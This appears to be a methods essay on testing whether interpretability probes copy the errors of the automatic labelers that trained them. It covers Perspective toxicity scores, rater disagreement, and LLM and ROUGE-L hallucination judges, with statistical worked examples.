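| Disagreement set | Comments on which a new panel overrules the original human label | Replies on which human annotators overrule the classifier |
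| What a low siding rate suggests | The probe learned the original raters' standards or mistakes | The probe learned the classifier's mistakes |

For the probe trained on human labels, the new panel has to differ from the old one in a useful way, such as by following a stricter written definition or by belonging to the group that the comments are about. Similar people given the same instructions would mostly differ from the old panel by chance.

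A probe trained on human labels also makes a good control for one trained on a classifier's labels. A researcher could train both on the same activations from the same comments and test them on held-out comments that the classifier got wrong. If the siding rate were 0.75 for the human-labeled probe and 0.35 for the other, the labels would have to explain the difference, because the activations and the difficulty of the comments are the same for both. Civil Comments has the human ratings this experiment needs. But Detoxify's RoBERTa model learned from ratings of this kind, and a classifier usually makes fewer errors on its own training data, so the comments should come from outside that data.

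A toxicity classifier can affect a probe even if it supplies none of the probe's labels. Google, DeepMind and Cohere have reported filtering their models' training text with Perspective or a similar method, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ+ content, and a model trained on little of this language may not represent the difference between a reclaimed slur and an attack. In a related test, Welbl and colleagues found that a linear toxicity probe had an F1 of 0.78 on their standard model and 0.73 on the model with the most heavily filtered training text.

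Researchers may also use the same classifier to evaluate the result. Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction from GPT-2's activations, and the average Perspective score of its output fell from 0.453 to 0.245. This shows that the direction affects something Perspective detects, but not how much of the drop human readers would notice, since removing harmless swear words would also lower the score. Hartmann and colleagues describe a more circular process, in which researchers label training data with Perspective, train a model on those labels and then use Perspective to evaluate it.

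### How much does it matter who rates?

All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Some of the disagreement depended on who the raters were. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others. If other raters called a comment toxic 30% of the time, LGBTQ+ raters would do so about 41% of the time. The odds were 1.84 times as high for raters who considered religion very important as for those who did not consider it important. People who had been targets of online abuse also flagged more comments, while those who had only witnessed it flagged fewer. Men and women did not differ significantly.

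Beliefs can also change which comments a rater considers toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Two panels of raters could therefore flag the same number of comments but disagree with the classifier on quite different ones.

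The best-known evidence for personalizing a classifier is weaker than it looks. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict which comments each participant would rather not see. A single Perspective cutoff for everyone had an accuracy of 0.37, separate cutoffs for demographic groups reached at most 0.44, and separate cutoffs for individuals reached 0.68. But the researchers chose the single cutoff to maximize F1, and its accuracy and its precision of 0.35 imply that it flagged almost every comment. Flagging no comments would have been right about two thirds of the time, almost as often as the individual cutoffs.

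*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from people who belong to the group mentioned in a post (insiders) with ratings from people who don't (outsiders). Three insiders and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts about eight groups. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders flagged more posts overall, especially those about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that insiders saw.

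Some of the 27.5% is due to chance, because each panel has only three people. If 20% of a population would call a post toxic, two random panels of three from that population would reach different majorities 19% of the time. But the differences in ratings were statistically significant, and chance alone would not make outsiders consistently harsher.

Suvarna and colleagues used the insiders' labels to test existing classifiers. Perspective was right on 58.6% of posts, OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6%, Llama Guard on 68.7% and the language model o4-mini on 69.7%. About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 60% of the time. They conclude that insiders' labels should be the standard, partly because a model fine-tuned on them scored 75.2%, while one fine-tuned on outsiders' labels scored 72.3%. But a model fine-tuned on the majority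 label of both groups scored 74.9%, only two posts fewer than the insider model on a test set of 669.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women have reclaimed. For each slur, six to nine members of the relevant community read 100 posts and said whether a moderation system should report each one if its writer belonged to the community, and whether it should if the writer didn't. When the writer was assumed to belong, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was only 0.17 to 0.20. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers and received no training, so another sample might have agreed more or less.

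The study also shows that the correct label for a text may depend on who wrote it. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's identity-attack score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if the author wasn't. The classifier's verdict on the same words can therefore be wrong for one author and correct for another. A probe given only the text can't distinguish the two cases, so annotators need to know what to assume about the author. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and that its use of reclaimed slurs should not be considered safe.

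### One comment, three targets

Suppose that Perspective gives a comment 0.7 and that 4 of 10 raters call it toxic. Three of the ten belong to the group that the comment is about, and two of those three call it toxic. With a cutoff of 0.5, Perspective labels the comment toxic. Whether this counts as a disagreement depends on the target:

| Target | Human answer | Does Perspective disagree? |
|---|---|---|
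| Majority of all raters | Not toxic (4 of 10) | Yes |
| Majority of the targeted group | Toxic (2 of 3) | No |
| Full distribution of ratings | 40% call it toxic | Perhaps; the gap is 1.9 standard errors |

The standard error of the raters' share is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10) = 0.155, so the gap between 0.7 and 0.4 is 1.9 standard errors. If exactly 70% of all readers would call the comment toxic, four or fewer of ten random raters would still do so about 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 comments for which a score of 0.7 is exactly right, about 47 would therefore get four or fewer toxic votes. A majority vote would put all 47 in the disagreement set, although Perspective had made no mistake. With 100 raters and the same 40% share, the gap would be about six standard errors, which chance could not plausibly explain.

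The choice of target also changes how the comment counts when evaluating a probe. Suppose a probe scores it at 0.3 and so labels it "not toxic". If the target is the majority of all raters, the probe has avoided one of the labeler's mistakes, and its siding rate goes up. If the target is the targeted group's majority, the probe has made a mistake on a comment that the labeler got right. The comment is then outside the disagreement set and lowers the probe's accuracy on undisputed items. A researcher who chose the target after seeing the probe's output could make the same probe look better or worse.

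The overall majority suits a forum whose moderators want to apply the standards of its average reader. It is also the easiest target to compare with older datasets. But it gives people targeted by a comment no more weight than anyone else, and they may be too few to affect the result. The result can also depend on which raters are chosen. If 55% of all readers would call a comment toxic, four or fewer raters would call it toxic in 26% of random samples of ten.

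Using the majority judgement of a named group makes more sense when the group bears most of the harm or knows something that others don't. In the study by Chance and colleagues, for example, Perspective gave a high identity-attack score to a post that used a word that can be an anti-gay slur as British slang for cigarettes. But this approach needs enough raters from the group. If 30% of its members would call a comment toxic, a majority of a random panel of three would do so 22% of the time, compared with 10% for a panel of nine. Even with a large panel, the majority can hide a close split among the group's members.

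The full distribution shows that split, distinguishing a 6–4 vote from a unanimous one. It suits a probe whose score should rise with the share of readers who would object. But it needs many raters per comment, and someone still has to decide which population they represent. A moderation system must also turn the distribution into a decision, for example by hiding any comment that at least 30% of readers would object to.

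One dataset can serve all three targets if the researcher keeps every individual rating and records, with the raters' consent, which of them belong to the relevant groups. The researcher could choose a main target in advance and report the siding rate for all three. If a probe's rate is 0.8 for the overall majority and 0.4 for the targeted group, anyone who claims that the probe tracks toxicity has to specify whose view of toxicity they mean.

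### Scoring a probe when raters disagree

Kumar and colleagues cite *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021), which found that disagreement among raters may explain why classifiers do well on benchmarks but badly in use. A benchmark usually compares a classifier with one combined label per comment, so agreeing with 6 of 10 raters earns the same credit as agreeing with all 10.

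The simplest way to adjust for this is to compare the probe with individual ratings. If a share *r* of raters calls a comment toxic, the label "toxic" matches a randomly chosen rater with probability *r*, and "not toxic" matches with probability 1 − *r*. Suppose 70% of raters choose the majority label on every comment in a disagreement set. A probe that always gives the majority label would then match 70% of individual ratings, and an exact copy of the classifier would match 30%. The probe's agreement with raters can therefore range only from 30% to 70%, because no single label can match every rater when they disagree.

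Researchers can also avoid yes-or-no labels altogether. Let *L* be the classifier's score for a comment, *r* the share of raters who call it toxic, and *p* the probe's score. If the probe's score lies partway between the other two, then

p = L + β(r − L),

where β is 0 for a copy of the classifier and 1 for a probe that matches the raters. Least squares gives the estimate

β = Σ(p − L)(r − L) / Σ(r − L)².

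This estimate is too low when there are few raters, because chance differences between raters inflate the gaps in the denominator. If *n* people rate each comment, subtracting r(1 − r)/(n − 1) from each term in the denominator corrects for this on average.

Suppose the classifier gives every comment 0.7, the true share of readers who would object is always 0.4, and the probe gives 0.5. The probe's score is two thirds of the way from the classifier's score to the readers' share, so β should be 0.67. With ten raters per comment, the average squared gap is 0.09 + 0.024 = 0.114, and the uncorrected estimate is 0.06/0.114 = 0.53. Subtracting 0.024 from the denominator gives 0.67.

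The sums should cover all the annotated comments, not just those with large gaps. A large gap often means that a comment got unusual raters by chance, and the correction doesn't account for selecting comments this way. Also, if a probe was trained on yes-or-no labels, its scores may not be readable as shares of readers. Before computing β, a researcher could use a separate set of comments to rescale both the probe's scores and the classifier's to match the raters' shares. Rescaling only the probe's scores would move them toward the raters' shares and could make a copy of the classifier look independent.

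### Building disagreement sets after Perspective closes

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, and nobody will be able to get its label for a new text after that. It has accepted no new requests since February, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Researchers who still have access and want to test a probe trained on Perspective's labels should score their texts before the shutdown and save the texts, the raw scores and the date. They can collect the human labels later.

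The deadline matters most for probes that read a language model's own replies, because those texts are usually new. For older texts, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 public datasets. Comparing these scores with the datasets' human labels could produce a large disagreement set without new annotation. The release contains identifiers instead of texts, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. They also need to check where each dataset's labels came from. The labels in RealToxicityPrompts, for example, came from Perspective itself.

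Archived scores may also differ from the ones that trained a particular probe, because Jigsaw updated Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A probe trained on the older labels could disagree with the newer scores on those prompts even if it had copied its labeler perfectly. If the human labels match the newer scores, those prompts would not be in the disagreement set, and the test would miss the copying. Scores saved when the probe was trained are therefore best, as long as they include held-out items. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so annotators should see only that part, or the researcher should leave out longer texts.

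Hartmann and colleagues find problems with all the main replacements. Detoxify is open, so a researcher can save a copy and get the same scores years later, but it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change without notice. Guard models such as Llama Guard, and general language models used as judges, let researchers write their own definition into the prompt. The prompt then becomes part of the labeler, so researchers need to save its exact wording with the results.

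A new labeler needs a new disagreement set, but the human ratings can be reused. A researcher can run the new labeler on the same texts, find where its labels conflict with the ratings, and collect more ratings only if there are too few conflicts of either kind.

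## Where do automatic truth labels and people differ?

Automatic truth labelers that compare an answer with a reference differ from people mostly by rejecting answers that people accept, especially long, hedged or incomplete ones. Labelers that search the web also miss errors. People can settle many disputes about truth by looking up the answer, which is less often possible in disputes about toxicity. Evidence can't settle some disputes about truth because they depend on a rule, such as whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement).

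### Word overlap with a reference answer

The cheapest labeler only compares words. It starts from questions with known reference answers and labels a model's answer "hallucinated" if it shares too few words with the reference. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has ℓ words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, the score is

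F1 = 2ℓ / (n + m).

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses a common score cutoff of 0.3 and gives examples of answers it mislabels. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies in a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends with "1813". The reference is just "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer is labeled "hallucinated". Another model answers "23 episodes" where the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes.

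If the reference is a single word, an answer of six or more words always scores below 0.3, even if it contains that word. The labels therefore depend heavily on answer length, a regular cue that a probe could learn.

The same study had three volunteers judge 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to questions from Google searches. The researchers also labeled the answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini, which saw the reference answers. The published precision, recall and agreement figures imply these counts:

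| Labeler | Matched the volunteers | Flagged an answer they accepted | Accepted an answer they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 97 | 100 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 173 | 24 | 3 |

Both labelers would probably do better on a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two conflicted. At most 130 of the 200 answers can be conflicts, although the appendix describes all of them that way. Exactly one labeler matches the volunteers on each conflict, so 200 conflicts would make the first column add up to 200 instead of 270. GPT-4o mini must have been right on at least 79% of the conflicts.

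### A language-model judge with a reference answer

A language-model judge uses the question and the reference to label the model's answer as correct or incorrect. It can accept a full sentence containing "1813" as a correct answer. Its remaining errors tend to go in one direction, as GPT-4o mini's 24 false alarms and 3 misses suggest.

Fujikawa and Sato found the same pattern in GPT-5 mini, which they used to label the training data for several hallucination detectors. They worried that a probe trained on such labels could learn "the judge's idiosyncrasies rather than factual error", so they compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with TruthfulQA's human labels. The two matched on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. In 83 of the 87 disagreements, GPT-5 mini rejected an answer that people had marked correct, typically because the answer was hedged or incompletely phrased.

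This check measures the judge's accuracy but does not show what the probes learned. The 87 disagreements could serve as a disagreement set, but the human label is "correct" on 83 of them. A probe that calls every answer correct would therefore have a siding rate of 95% without having learned anything about truth. Reporting the judge's two kinds of mistake separately would reveal this, because the probe would match the human label on none of the other four items. But four items are too few for a precise estimate. Even a probe that got all four right would have a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 100%.

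The 95.3% also excludes 147 of the original 2,000 answers, which Fujikawa and Sato dropped because GPT-5 mini rejected them at first but a second check passed them. GPT-5 mini's first verdicts would have matched the human labels on 88.3% of the 2,000 if people had marked all 147 correct, and on 95.7% if people had marked them all incorrect.

The same rule removed about 3% of the answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 18% to 25% of the answers to SQuAD. SQuAD's questions were written about specific passages. The models did not see these passages, and without them many of the questions probably have no single clear answer. The detectors' test scores therefore exclude many answers on which the judge's first verdict was doubtful.

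Language-model judges and people should agree more often when an answer is easy to compare with the reference. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would hallucinate when answering a question about a picture. A language-model judge supplied the labels by comparing each answer with a reference. Two thirds of the questions call for a yes or no, which leaves little room for hedging or partial answers.

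In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented people, companies and places, so any definite answer was a hallucination and the only correct response was to decline. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, needed no facts to label the responses, and it matched a manual check on all 200 sampled. A test on such questions would produce almost no disagreements, and the perfect match is weak evidence of how well Gemini judges answers about real people.

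### A language model with web search

Long answers rarely have a reference to compare against, so Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date, number and citation in an answer and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They told it to ignore small technicalities and look for things the model had clearly made up. Claude sometimes returned phrases that did not appear in the answer, so the researchers discarded any they could not match to the text.

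To check the labels, a human annotator searched the web for 50 of the selected phrases without seeing Claude's verdicts. The annotator agreed with Claude on 42 (84%, 95% confidence interval 71% to 92%). Because Claude had selected the phrases, this check could not detect errors in phrases Claude left out.

The eight disagreements are too few to show what a probe learned. If a probe matched the human label on four of them, the confidence interval for how often it matches the human label when the two labels differ would run from 22% to 78%, so it might repeat most of Claude's mistakes or avoid most of them. Even with seven matches, the interval would run from 53% to 98%. Some of the eight may also be the annotator's mistakes, and the study does not report how many went in each direction. At the same disagreement rate, an annotator would have to check about 600 phrases to find the 96 disagreements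 needed for a margin of error of ten percentage points.

### Planted errors as a disagreement set

Researchers don't need human labels for errors they planted themselves, because they already know where each one is. Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and then introduce 904 errors, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quote.

Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and never selected the other 175 for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked.

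These passages contain everything a disagreement test needs:

| Text in the passage | Known answer | Label the probe would train on | Probe is right if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 729 caught errors | False | Hallucinated | Flags the error |
| 175 missed errors | False | Not hallucinated | Flags the error |
| Unchanged entities that Claude flagged | True | Hallucinated | Leaves the entity unflagged |
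| Unchanged entities that Claude accepted | True | Not hallucinated | Leaves the entity unflagged |

The two middle rows form the disagreement set and include both kinds of mistake. The other two rows provide comparison items from the same passages. To run the test, a researcher would feed each passage through the language model, take the probe's highest score within each altered or unchanged phrase, and compare it with the cutoff. The study's main results and appendices include no probe scores on these passages, so they do not show whether the probes make the same mistakes as Claude.

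Suppose a probe flags 70% of the errors that Claude caught and 60% of those it missed, as well as 10% of the entities that Claude rightly accepted and 35% of those it wrongly flagged. The siding rate is then 0.60 for missed errors and 0.65 for false flags. These sum to 1.25, which is above 1, so the probe leans toward the truth on the disputed items. But its accuracy is lower on these items than on the ones Claude labeled correctly. It falls from 0.70 to 0.60 on real errors and from 0.90 to 0.65 on true statements. Both drops could be explained by the probe copying Claude's labels or by the disputed items being harder.

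In this example, the drop is larger for false flags, which is plausible given how Obeso and colleagues trained their probes. During training, a word inside a phrase that Claude checked counts ten times as much as a word outside one. A false flag therefore gives each wrongly labeled word ten times the weight that a missed error does. The researchers chose this weighting partly so that the probes would not be penalized heavily for flagging errors that Claude had missed, and testing the probes on the planted errors could show whether it worked.

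A few precautions would make the test more reliable:

- A missed error may lie outside the definition of a hallucinated entity. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution, and only the claimed connection might be false. A probe that ignores such an error may simply be following the narrower definition, so these cases belong in a separate group.
- Some of Claude's false flags may be justified. The figure of 15.8% includes "Insufficient Information" verdicts, and the rewriting step may have introduced mistakes of its own, although the researchers did not notice any. Checking a sample by hand would help.
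- The passages average nine planted errors each, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole passages. If the 175 missed errors were independent, the margin would be at most about seven points.

The passages also come from a different model than the one whose activations the probe reads, though this may matter little. Obeso and colleagues tested a stronger type of probe, which also adjusts the language model slightly, on text by other models. Its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text.

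### Replacing one judge with another

Fujikawa and Sato also tested their detectors against a second judge from a different company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 300 answers from each of 12 combinations of model and question set, using the same criterion as GPT-5 mini. Their labels matched on 94.1% of the 3,600 answers. Without retraining, the main detector's AUROC fell from 0.897 against GPT-5 mini's labels to 0.879 against Sonnet's.

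A detector that copied many of GPT-5 mini's mistakes could still score well against Sonnet's labels, so the small drop does not show that the detector did not learn GPT-5 mini's labeling patterns. Even an exact copy of GPT-5 mini would lose only about 0.06 if correct and incorrect answers were equally common and the judges' disagreements were split evenly between the two.

The drop doesn't prove that the detectors copied GPT-5 mini either. All seven lost between 0.013 and 0.024, and semantic entropy probes lost the most. In their original form, these probes learn to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, without using a judge's verdicts, so copying GPT-5 mini would be an odd explanation for their loss. Sonnet's labels may be harder to predict because they contain more mistakes or follow a slightly different standard.

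Differences in labeling standards seem to matter. Detectors lost the most on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, at 0.04 to 0.06 each. On the other question sets, no detector lost more than 0.014 on average. Sonnet marked fewer BioASQ answers as hallucinated than GPT-5 mini did, and most of the difference came from partly correct lists.

The researchers then had Sonnet recheck 2,013 of the answers with a web search, including every answer the judges disagreed on. The main detector's AUROC rose only from 0.879 to 0.883, so missing evidence probably explains little of the original drop.

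Obeso and colleagues instead saw scores rise when they relabeled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than the original labeler, Claude 4 Sonnet. The AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for one probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for another. If the probes had mainly learned quirks peculiar to Sonnet, their scores should have fallen. But the two labelers come from the same company and may label in many of the same ways. Each also selected which phrases to check, so the two sets of scores may cover somewhat different phrases.

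Human labeling could usefully start with the answers on which the two judges, GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5.5, disagree (about 210 of the 3,600), plus a sample of those on which they agree.

### What changes when a judge replaces word overlap

Replacing overlap labels with a judge's labels can change scores far more. *The Illusion of Progress* scored several detectors against both kinds of label. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B's answers to the Google questions when the prompt contained no example answers:

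| Detector | Against ROUGE-L labels | Against GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank (how spread out the activations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model finds its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers vary in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Counting words was the best of these detectors under the overlap labels, because ROUGE-L penalizes long answers. Length is still somewhat informative, since the Mistral answers that the judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer, but most of its apparent predictive power came from ROUGE-L's length penalty.

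In another experiment, repeating sentences in the model's answers four times raised one AUROC against ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the repetition added no information.

The study reports drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity, and it is the loss of 0.268 divided by the new score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%, but perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5. Some scores rose, so overlap labels do not always inflate a detector's score. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, for example, semantic entropy went from 0.769 to 0.832.

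The changes are large partly because the two labelers often disagree. ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers to the Google questions and GPT-4o mini accepted 39.0%, so they disagree on at least 31% of the answers, compared with 6% between GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5.5.

None of the detectors in the table learned from ROUGE-L's labels. They scored well because they respond to length, as ROUGE-L does, or to something correlated with length. A low siding rate can have the same cause, so it does not by itself prove that a probe learned its errors from its training labels. Training a second probe on human labels for the same answers would help separate the two explanations.

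Relabeling a whole test set shows how much the labeler's mistakes affect the overall score and the choice of detector. In the table, relabeling moves semantic entropy from last place to first. A siding rate can't show this, because it leaves out how common the disputed answers are and how well the detector does on the rest. But relabeling doesn't show which label a detector follows when the two conflict, and the new labels may be wrong too. A researcher with human labels for a random sample can report both the siding rate and the change in the overall score.

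### Why people disagree about truth

People may disagree about an answer because one of them hasn't seen the evidence. An annotator with five minutes may not find the document that confirms a date, and a long source is easy to misread. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) scored probes for unsupported statements against labels that three annotators had reconciled. Another professional annotator, who had studied the training data and completed a practice round, classified whole responses less accurately than the probes on all three tasks, as measured by F1. The gap reached 20 points for news summaries, where the annotator had to check each statement against a long article.

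The probes may have had an advantage if they had learned the original annotators' conventions. But a disagreement set based on that one annotator's labels could have counted some of the probes' correct answers as errors.

More evidence can settle these disputes if it exists, but if no public record confirms or contradicts a date, the researcher needs a rule for unverifiable claims. Obeso and colleagues count "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. Fujikawa and Sato use the same annotations for long answers but count only "Not Supported". They call an answer hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked phrases have that label. An answer with 12 supported phrases, one not supported and one unverifiable would pass under this rule, because only 7% of its phrases count against it. If unverifiable phrases also counted, the share would be 14% and the answer would fail.

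**Outdated facts** cause disputes when the reference answer used to be correct. Lu and colleagues warn that an answer that differs from the one in their dataset may be a valid alternative or reflect a change since the data was collected, especially for questions about occupations and chief executives. A dated source can show who ran a company in a given year, but it settles the dispute only if the definition of a true answer specifies whether the answer should be true when the reference was written, when the model was trained or when the annotator checks it.

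People can agree on every fact and still label hedged or partial answers differently. One annotator may accept three correct names out of five, while another requires all five. Checking the names again won't resolve this, so the written definition has to specify how much of an answer must be right and whether "possibly 1813" counts as an answer of 1813.

Refusals are an extreme case. *CHORD* (2026) uses a GPT-4o judge to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then groups abstentions with the correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. This choice can affect a large share of a dataset, since Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions in one of the latter study's tests.

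If a labeler counted those refusals as hallucinations and annotators did not, they would disagree on 22% of the answers even if they agreed on every fact. If they also disagreed on 5% of the remaining answers, refusals would make up 85% of the disagreement set. How often a probe sided with the labeler would then mostly reflect whether it had learned to count refusals as hallucinations.

**Ambiguous questions** can have several correct answers. One question in *The Illusion of Progress* asks for an element that a topographic map shows. The reference answer is "relief", and the model answered "elevation", which the paper also considers correct. Evidence can show that both answers are acceptable, but not which one the question's writer had in mind. Annotators should be allowed to accept any answer that is correct under a reasonable reading, and to mark questions that are too vague to judge.

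A researcher can sort the disputed items by these causes before computing a siding rate. Disputes over evidence or dates can go to an adjudicator with better sources. For disputes over hedging, partial answers, refusals and unverifiable claims, the researcher should first check the items against the written definition and report their siding rate separately. If a probe follows the labeler on those items, it may have learned a different rule for what counts as true, and the natural remedy would be to retrain it on labels that follow the intended rule.
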